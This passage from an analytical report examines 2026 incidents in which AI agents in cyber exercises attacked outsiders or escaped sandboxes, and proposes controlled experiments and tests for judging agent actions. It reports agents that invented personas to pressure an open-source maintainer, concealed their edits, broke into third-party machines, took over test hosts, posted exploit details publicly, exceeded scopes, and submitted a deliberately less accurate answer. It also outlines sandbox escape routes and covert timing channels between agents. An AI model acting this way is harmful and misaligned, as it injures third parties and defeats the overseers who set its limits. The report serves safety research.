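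Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that examine a model's internal activity showed weak signs of doubt that the model hadn't expressed. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tools picked up an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive because the tools can produce false readings.

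### Opus 4.7 and permission

Believing that the target was simulated doesn't explain what Opus 4.7 did. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the target was a real operating company, the model said yes in 89% of answers. It also said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to be there. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, because the exercise network could reach the site and the names matched.

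This was also a false belief, but about scope, and the model had hardly examined it. In just 1.5% of replays, it questioned who owned the site or who had authorised the attack. When researchers asked exactly who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The two mistakes call for different corrections, as Anthropic's edits to the transcripts show.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result in the replays |
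|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs of a real network | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the scope just before it acted | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | Acted in 67% |
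| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the site forbidding access | Acted in 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Acted in none |
| Internal model | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% |
| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Stopped in none |
| Internal model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in all |

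Evidence about what was real had little effect on Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 unless it was unmistakable. Telling them what they were allowed to do worked much better. This supports Anthropic's later advice to write boundaries as instructions rather than as descriptions of the environment. If the bakery's tester can add only one sentence, "attack only the order server" would probably prevent more harm than "the internet connection is live".

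Less encouragingly, the reminder's effect fell by more than half after three turns of the model's own work, and a prompt given at the start of a run may be a thousand turns old by the time it matters. But Anthropic inserted the reminder when the model was already pursuing a plan, and an instruction at the start might have stopped the plan from forming. The replays can't test this, because they begin partway through a run and keep everything the model has already done. A laboratory could reasonably state the scope at the start and repeat it before risky actions.

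### Letting the agent give up

The internal model also responded when Anthropic added an instruction, absent from the original exercise, allowing the agent to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it always abandoned the task within four turns. When the replays started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in 40% of them.

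A fourth incident involved a model that was unable to give up. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, but meanwhile it explored further, broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

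A working way for the agent to end the task would probably have prevented that break-in, even with the connection left open and the briefing still false. It would also be easy to provide. It is less likely to help with a model like Mythos 5, whose target was still running and which had found what looked like a promising route to the flag. It is also unclear how often agents would use the option to quit tasks that were merely hard.

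### How independent is this evidence?

Anthropic designed these experiments, built the models and had AI graders classify most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages, because a badly calibrated grader would affect both conditions. Its account also became harsher between July and September. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what the models said.

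METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic granted it access in October, as reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR has also published a separate assessment of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That assessment relies only on the risk report, so it doesn't check the experiments described here.

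### Similar cases at other developers

A false or incomplete briefing may also have contributed to the break-in by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. A tester had left the internet connection open, and Meta presents the break-in in its notice as a problem with a third party's evaluation.

Irregular ran both that exercise and Anthropic's, so the two cases aren't independent evidence that models generally behave this way. They do show that the same kind of mistake in setting up a test can lead different developers' models into third parties' systems. Neither the models nor Irregular seems solely to blame, since the setup was mistaken but the models could still choose what to do with the connection.

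Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 doesn't fit this pattern well, because it found its own way out of a closed test. A more accurate description of the network would have done little to discourage it from leaving, but a clear instruction not to leave might have worked.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI's incident involved no false statement about the internet. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security exercises. It gave seven models a capture-the-flag task like Anthropic's and ran it 122 times. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and had not told them to avoid using it or to avoid deceiving people.

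In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A maintainer rejected the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several attempts failed narrowly and were stopped by alert people rather than by any technical barrier.

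According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. All seven had open internet access and were missing the same prohibition, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. The difference between models may still be smaller than it looks, because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

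Mythos 5 also called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Nobody at AISI had told it that the internet was simulated, so an agent can form this convenient false belief without being told anything false.

### Correcting the facts one at a time

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's own follow-up, tested how much correction the model needed. They used compaction, in which the harness replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the agent can keep working. The summary in the original run described real people and services as simulated, so the model's earlier mistake carried over into its later work. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral language, then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet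 was real.

With each version of the summary, the model continued its task in a simulation and was separately asked about the maintainer and the scope. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications made no difference when it continued the task. Even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

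The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in three of the 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is far too high for a model with an open internet connection. The explicit prohibition still greatly reduced the rate from 25 out of 25, which 16 true statements had not done. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that scope instructions would normally appear in a prompt, where a model might give them more weight than in a summary.

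This result is consistent with what Anthropic found for Opus 4.7, where a prohibition worked but extra realism didn't. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, in which one plain statement that the host was real stopped the upload. When the replay began, the AISI agent had already put a lot of work into its plan and was about to submit its code. That might explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

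Like Mythos 5, five of the other six models in the comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers.

The models often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a configuration file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which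 is the point in dispute. Every invalid argument they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

### The same situation with different models

A model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do because of its training, is easiest to see when several models face the same situation. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges, each with a specified, in-scope target for the agent. They recorded how often each model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and its reasons in the cases where it held back.

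| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
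| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The range from 0% to 60% is strong evidence that disposition matters. However, GPT-5.5 never attacked mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might attack. The newer Claude models also suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to a real exercise. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the replies from its tools were fabricated.

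Anthropic's simulations put the models in roughly the same order but gave very different rates. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic counted a wider range of harms, and the model running its simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 scored 1% in one test and 31% in another, which suggests that circumstances also matter a great deal, even for a model with a comparatively good disposition. In every harmful run in Anthropic's simulations, the tested model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

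Comparing differently trained versions of one model gives cleaner evidence. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. On those tasks, it rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained a second version without these tasks and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5. The company now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake.

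A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic also trained another model in the opposite direction, deliberately using 80 flawed tasks that agents could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, whereas the eight production models Anthropic tested never did.

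A false briefing partly explains Anthropic's incidents, but it can't explain AISI's. Clear prohibitions prevented most of the attacks in the replays, though Mythos 5 sometimes ignored them. Its training is the most likely reason it needed such explicit instructions.

### An experiment to separate the causes

In a preliminary finding, OpenAI reported that attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure fell to under 1% of the baseline rate with its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any particular task). The reduction is very large, but the number of remaining attacks depends on the baseline rate and the number of runs. If agents had attacked in 5% of runs before, fewer than one run in 2,000 would still end in an attack, and a laboratory that launched 20,000 runs might see as many as ten.

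The comparison also changes both the harness and the instructions, so the agents may have attacked less because their instructions were clearer or because an attack was harder to carry out. OpenAI's result is good news for users of its products, but it doesn't show which part of the set-up a tester should copy.

A controlled experiment would vary one thing at a time. In the bakery exercise, the order server could be down in every run, to create the temptation that led several real agents astray. The tester would then vary three things independently:

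- **The briefing.** Half the agents read that the network has no internet connection, which is false, and half read that it has one.
- **The instruction.** Half are told to attack the order server and nothing else, and half receive no limits.
- **The training.** Half the runs use an ordinary version of a model, and half use a version of the same model with extra training in stopping at limits.

These choices give eight combinations. If false belief is the main cause of break-ins, correcting the briefing should prevent most of them even when the agent has no stated limits. If the missing instruction is the main cause, adding it should work about equally well under either briefing. Any break-ins that remain when the briefing is true and the instruction is clear must come mainly from the model's disposition, and comparing the two versions of the model would show how much training can reduce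 them.

Instructions and false beliefs may also interact. An instruction not to harm real companies will not restrain an agent that has decided no real company is present, whereas an instruction to attack only the order server applies whatever the agent believes. The experiment could include both instructions to measure how much the wording matters.

Such an experiment would need far more runs than AISI's incident provides. To detect a change that cuts the break-in rate from 20% to 10%, a tester needs about 200 runs on each side of the comparison. Every run counts towards all three comparisons, so 400 runs, or 50 for each of the eight combinations, would be enough to measure the main effects. Measuring the interactions would take more.

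The hardest part is making the outsider convincing. In the experiments so far, the network was simulated, so an agent that dismissed it as fake was correct. The tester could instead put a second bakery's website on the real internet, own it under another name and block every other outside address. The site would have genuine security certificates, and a break-in would hurt nobody. To find out what the agent believed, the tester could pause a copy of each run and question the copy, so the question couldn't influence the original.

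## Can a sandbox hold against an agent built to break it?

The experiment with the second bakery is safe only if the agent can't get past the block on all other addresses. The incidents of 2026 are a poor guide to whether it could, because most of the agents that got out used a connection somebody had left open or a service that already had a path to the outside. A carefully closed sandbox might do much better, but even after decades of sandbox engineering, serious flaws have often gone unnoticed for years.

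### Old flaws in ordinary sandboxes

Every container on a machine uses the host's kernel, so one flaw in the kernel can expose them all. Dirty COW, a flaw in how the Linux kernel manages memory, had existed for about nine years when it became public in October 2016. Phil Oester found it while responding to a security incident, which suggests that somebody else had found it first. The kernel's developers fixed it, but the fix protected only the machines whose owners installed it.

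In February 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. The flaw let a hostile container take control of the host. It affected every version of runc up to that point, and the maintainers fixed it in a new release. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) later included a test for AI agents based on this flaw.

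A virtual machine has its own kernel, but the software that runs it can fail too. On Linux hosts, the core of that software is KVM, the part of the host's kernel that keeps virtual machines apart. Krčmář's *Januscape* reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a flaw in KVM on both Intel and AMD processors. The flaw became public in July 2026. Antipov's *16 лет в коде* ("16 years in the code", 2026) reports that it let the system inside a virtual machine crash the physical server. An update to the host's kernel fixed the flaw.

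PwnEscape followed three months later. Vercel, a cloud company, had offered $1 million in prizes to people who could break its sandbox, which runs each customer's code in Firecracker, a deliberately minimal kind of virtual machine. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes finding a way through within three days and seeing no mistake in Vercel's setup. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, outside Firecracker. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the results.

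On Vercel's live service, the flaw let a guest read the host's memory, although nobody in the challenge showed they had read a customer's data. Yibelo took full control of a host, but only in a laboratory copy. The fix adds a check at five places in the networking code. Its author describes it as "a defence in depth measure" and deliberately left a fuller check for later.

### Which layers fail most often

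Engineers usually trust the core of a virtual machine more than what surrounds it, such as its settings, the host's kernel and the services it uses. Escapes by AI agents mostly fit that view. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in a package repository. In September, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026), an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot because OpenAI had misconfigured a service that looks up internet addresses. When OpenAI had agents attack its defences, they found new routes to the internet, some of them through the systems that collected measurements, kept logs and managed logins.

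These services are easy to overlook because they don't seem like part of the sandbox. A logging system has to accept data from inside the sandbox and make it available outside, so it has the same basic weakness as the repository.

The core itself held up less well in 2026. Januscape was a flaw in KVM, and a second KVM flaw became public in November. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used the second flaw to read 127 GB of a host's memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean. It affected AMD machines that let customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) describes another flaw, found by an AI, that let a guest take over the program running it, but only in particular set-ups.

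It is hard to measure how often each kind of failure happens. Flaws in shared software get a public identifier and a news story, but a mistake in one company's settings usually gets neither, so public lists probably undercount misconfigurations. The surroundings seem to fail more often than the core, and they are also the easiest part to fix. For example, a tester who removes an unnecessary logging connection from the bakery exercise no longer has to check it for flaws. The core can still fail, though, because people have overlooked a mistake in its code for as long as 16 years.

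### SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well AI agents can break out of containers. Each agent works at a command line inside a container with a planted weakness and tries to retrieve a flag from the machine outside. That machine is a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox. The outer layer protected the researchers' own computers but did less to protect outsiders, because the agents could connect to the internet, much as they could in AISI's July exercises.

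The benchmark has 18 tasks. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the program that runs a container or the privileges it grants, and six involve the kernel. Some weaknesses are simple mistakes, such as giving a container control over the whole host, and others are documented flaws, such as Dirty COW. The agents were told they were in a container and had to escape, but they had to find the weakness themselves.

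Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). One expert rated the difficulty of the tasks, and two others checked the ratings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Time an expert would need | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | Escaped in nearly every attempt |
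| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Each escaped in 40% of attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Never escaped |

The easy tasks are the most worrying because they reproduce mistakes people make when they set up a test in a hurry. An attempt often cost only about a dollar, so an agent that fails can cheaply try again. Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of all its attempts, compared with 49% for Opus 4.5.

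During development, the agents also found four routes that the researchers hadn't planned. In one case, a model logged in to the virtual machine with a default password left by the set-up software and reached the flag without exploiting the planted weakness. The researchers had assumed that the container was the only thing between the agent and the flag. They turned off password logins, replaced the default keys and checked the transcripts of successful runs for other surprises. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* treats the episode as evidence of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious people design the container. It is good evidence, because the researchers overlooked the default password even though they were building a test of escapes.

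### Two months later

Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested several newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task, including the hardest, which had previously gone unsolved. It got the flag in all but 14 attempts, and in those 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, generally because the agent had crashed it.

Part of this improvement came from letting the newer models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as before. But Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same limit and failed 30 to 32 times each, so the model also mattered a great deal.

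Some of the crashes brought down the outer virtual machine as well as the container. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures, reasoning that in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That is fair for a single, closely watched agent, but a laboratory running thousands of agents might mistake a crash for an ordinary fault and restart the sandbox.

### Ability and inclination

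The researchers planted every weakness and told every agent to escape. The prompt described a legitimate security company and gave the agent permission "to do anything necessary to complete the challenge". Nobody was monitoring the agents, and they didn't need to be stealthy. The results therefore show what a model can do to a faulty container when told to escape, not how often it would try to escape on its own or how likely it is to escape from a well-maintained sandbox.

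The scores are imperfect even as a measure of ability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. It initially refused four of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget. The researchers suspect that changes in training had weakened its skills as an agent, but some of the gap may reflect reluctance. A laboratory that treats such a low score as proof that its sandbox is safe could find that a more willing model escapes.

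The benchmark is most useful as a check on the sandbox. If a container setting lets an agent escape, nobody should use that setting around an offensive agent, whatever the agent's intentions. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating a plain container as insufficient. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine should be the minimum, with a tightly restricted container inside it.

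### An ordinary virtual machine with nothing planted

SandboxEscapeBench did not cover escapes from virtual machines, so it did not test the virtual machine isolation that the recommendation relies on. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes a test of it conducted in August for the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine that Dinaburg would normally use as a sandbox. The virtual machine had not been weakened for the test.

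After about an hour, the host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel still contained the Januscape flaw and had tried to exploit it. Dinaburg counts this as the first of three escapes, though the agent crashed the host rather than taking control of it.

Dinaburg installed the latest kernel available for Debian Linux and let the agent try again. It escaped through the library that gives the virtual machine its network connection. Debian still supplied a version of that library with a publicly known flaw and a second flaw that the library's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. Dinaburg then built the newest version of the virtual machine software from source code, without unnecessary features. The agent escaped after about 12 hours by combining four flaws, three of which were previously unknown.

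A different assumption failed each time: first that the host was up to date, then that installing every available update was enough, and finally that the newest code had no serious flaws left. Many careful administrators rely on the first two assumptions, and nearly everybody has to rely on the third.

The test involved one machine, which wasn't especially secure because it ran an older release of Debian with some of the processor's protections turned off. The agent started outside the virtual machine and connected to it from the host, so it may have learned more about the host than a confined agent could. Still, the set-up was realistic, since Dinaburg had been using it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning too much code that an attacker can reach.

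If the amount of code is the problem, smaller designs should do better, and some evidence suggests they do. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment, although vulnerabilities remained. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the company Escape, reports that agents broke out of misconfigured containers but never out of carefully restricted ones, some of which used gVisor to put its own kernel between the container and the host. Good configuration clearly helps, but PwnEscape got past a sandbox that was both small and well configured, because Firecracker still depends on the Linux kernel underneath it.

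### Proving that code has no flaws

Testing finds flaws only in the cases that somebody tries, while formal verification can rule them out for every case. An engineer writes a specification, an exact mathematical description of what a program must do, and then a proof that the code always follows it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

seL4 is the best-known verified operating system kernel. It consists mainly of 8,700 lines of C, while Linux has tens of millions of lines. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of C. The result is directly relevant to containment because a shared kernel is the main weakness of containers. A laboratory could put an agent and all its ordinary software in one compartment and rely on a verified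 kernel to keep that compartment separate.

The proof has limits, which seL4's developers state openly. The original research article, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the assembly code were correct. On supported processors, a tool now checks the compiler's output, so the proof no longer depends on trusting the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists start-up code and cache handling, which people have reviewed by hand, among the places where faults could remain.

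Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, explains that its proof about the flow of information covers data stored in the kernel but not timing channels, such as the one Lampson's program creates by alternating between heavy and light work. When OpenAI tested its own defences, attacking agents in separate virtual machines used a timing channel to exchange test secrets through the processor's shared cache, without opening a network connection. *The seL4 verification project* says Trustworthy Systems is working on protection against timing channels. For now, a verified kernel could stop one agent from taking over another but still let them communicate.

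A verified kernel also enforces whatever rules its users give it. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that a system built on seL4 isn't secure unless people design it well and start it up correctly. If the bakery's tester gives the agent's compartment an internet connection, the kernel will allow it.

### Cheaper proofs

Twenty person-years is far too much work for most software, but AI is quickly reducing the work that proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries all had fuzz tests already, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned the tests into statements about every input up to a certain size and then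 proved them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that, for 239 entry points (the places where a test passes data to a library), the program will finish normally without crashing or misusing memory. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

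This is the most encouraging result so far for containment. Sandboxes depend on many ordinary libraries, and a memory error in one of them can be enough to let an attacker in. For instance, OpenAI found a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, while testing its own defences. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for another compression format follows the published standard, so parts of the kernel itself can be verified this way.

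The proofs don't cover larger inputs, other ways into the same libraries, or programs that do several things at once. Most servers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V, although *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering an entire x86 program. Most importantly, software can do the wrong thing without crashing. A package repository proven never to crash could still pass an agent's request to the internet if its designers had allowed it to.

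*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that proofs are an ideal job for AI because the checker rejects every invalid one, so a model's mistakes only waste time. That is right, but somebody still has to choose what to prove, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this has become the harder part. For a kernel, the choice is fairly clear: no compartment may affect another except through approved channels. A working sandbox also has monitoring, file transfers and staff who need access, and its engineers would have to write down exactly what each may do. If they leave out the logging system, which people tend to forget, the agent may get out even though the proof is valid.

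### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of the first view need to show that a useful sandbox can hold against the strongest agents, and the published tests don't yet show that. Dinaburg attacked an ordinary virtual machine, SandboxEscapeBench used planted weaknesses, and the proofs cover components rather than a complete sandbox.

A better test would set the same agent, with the same budget, against four sandboxes: an ordinary container, a carefully restricted container, a minimal virtual machine on Linux and a minimal virtual machine on a verified kernel. All four would have the latest updates and no live connection to the outside. An independent team would set them up on physically disconnected machines, let the agent attack for weeks and publish every failure, including crashes. The agent would also have to complete some ordinary security tasks in each sandbox, because containing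 it proves little if the sandbox makes its work impossible.

One test without an escape wouldn't be enough, because a stronger model might arrive a month later. It would be more informative to measure how much work an agent needs to find each new escape after engineers have fixed the last one. At first, Dinaburg's agent froze the host after about an hour, but its final escape took about 12 hours of work on a better-maintained machine. Three attempts on one computer can't establish a trend. If the work required kept rising across several generations of models until agents found nothing even with very large budgets, the case for relying on barriers would be strong.

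If each new model instead broke the best sandbox about as easily as the last model had, fixing flaws would only delay the next escape. Escapes from the verified kernel would be especially informative. If an agent got out through a badly written rule or a forgotten service, engineers would need to write better specifications. Repeated escapes through the hardware, or through anything else the proofs assume is sound, would be much worse because engineers would have no reliable layer to build on.

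## Where resourcefulness ends and violation begins

Dinaburg's test and SandboxEscapeBench counted an escape as a success because the testers had told the agent to escape, but when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, it was a security incident. The agents used much the same skills in both situations, so technique can't separate resourcefulness from violation. Two earlier cases help show what does, because in each the developer was comfortable with part of what the model did and uneasy about the rest.

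### A target that never started

o1-preview was one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) describes testing it on capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions, using a version without the safety training of the released model. In one challenge, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container. A bug in OpenAI's test system prevented that container from starting, so there was nothing to attack.

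The model couldn't connect to its target, suspected a network fault and investigated. It found that it could reach a service that manages the containers on the machine hosting the test. A misconfiguration had left this service exposed. The model used it to identify the broken target and briefly tried to find out why the target hadn't started. When it couldn't fix the problem, it used the service to start a modified copy of the target, which gave it the flag.

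The separation between the agent's network and the infrastructure running the test had failed. OpenAI adds that its security didn't depend on that separation and that the infrastructure remained secure.

OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models, but also saw key elements of power seeking and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as access and resources. When its goal proved impossible, the model took control of the host and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Both descriptions are fair, because a technician who found a server down might well open the same management service but wouldn't then claim to have broken into the server.

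OpenAI observed reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks with o1-preview but not with the next model, o1, according to its *o1 System Card* (December 2024). This is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report giving o1 the broken challenge.

The model in the December tests was a near-final version of o1 that also had its safety training, unlike the version of o1-preview that captured the flag. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that the card's tests were largely not run on the model OpenAI released. The note doesn't show whether o1 would have given up on a target that was down.

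### An escape on request and some posts nobody requested

The second case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. During a behavioural test, an early version of the model had access to a secured sandbox computer. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

Anthropic had intended the sandbox to reach only a few chosen services. The model gained access to the wider internet, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model then went further and posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to demonstrate what it had achieved.

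Anthropic calls the posts "concerning and unasked-for". It also counts the broad internet access among the more worrying actions, but the access is harder to judge. The message had to leave the sandbox. If none of the permitted services could carry it, wider access was part of the request. If one could, the model took more access than it needed.

The posts are easier to judge because they added nothing to the test, since the researcher already had the email, and could have helped a stranger attack a similar system. Anthropic's newer rule for supervised escape tests, that a model must stop once it succeeds, would have covered them. The damage had limits, though. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model, and the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any of Anthropic's internal services.

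Other early versions went wrong in more ordinary work. A researcher asked one to end a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. It ended all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version was preparing code for a colleague and posted it publicly, which the colleague had not intended.

In a third case, the model was working on an estimation question and accidentally came across the exact answer by a method its instructions prohibited. Anthropic thinks it should have flagged this and declined to answer. Instead it worked out its own answer, reasoning that its submission must not be too accurate.

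Such cases were rare. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and found no clear cover-ups by the final version. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can take clients to more dangerous places than a careless novice could reach.

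### Six tests

These cases and the norms of human security testing suggest six questions to ask about an agent's action.

| Test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Had somebody with authority over the system permitted the action? | NIST's guidance for human testers |
| Did the purpose of the task require it? | Inferred from the o1-preview and Mythos Preview cases |
| Who bears the consequences? | Adapted from NIST's rule that other owners must consent |
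| Can somebody undo it? | Adapted from Anthropic's warning to users about harm that is hard to reverse |
| Did the agent disclose it? | NIST's requirement to keep logs, and Anthropic's view of the estimation case |
| Did the agent stop or ask when in doubt? | NIST's guidance for human testers |

Only the questions about permission and stopping come almost unchanged from an existing standard. None of these organisations combines all six questions, so the choice of questions, the weight given to each and the verdicts below are this report's synthesis, which a developer could reasonably dispute.

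A task's purpose is different from the condition for passing it. OpenAI wanted to know whether o1-preview could exploit a flaw in the target, and the flag was only evidence of that. The model had to use the host to get the flag, but nothing it did there showed that it could exploit the flaw.

Permission should be the first test. An action that nobody with authority permitted is a violation, however well the agent does on the other tests. How serious the violation is depends on its consequences and whether they can be undone. Whether the agent stopped and disclosed what it did helps people judge how far to trust it next time.

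An agent could excuse acting without permission by arguing that the action is acceptable in other respects. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, its internal research model considered taking over exposed cloud infrastructure. It reasoned that this would be harmless and reversible, that the alternative was no flag, and that a careful, minimal and documented use was defensible. A conscientious engineer might say the same about a system they were responsible for, but the model was not responsible for this infrastructure and had no permission to use it.

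### Eight episodes compared

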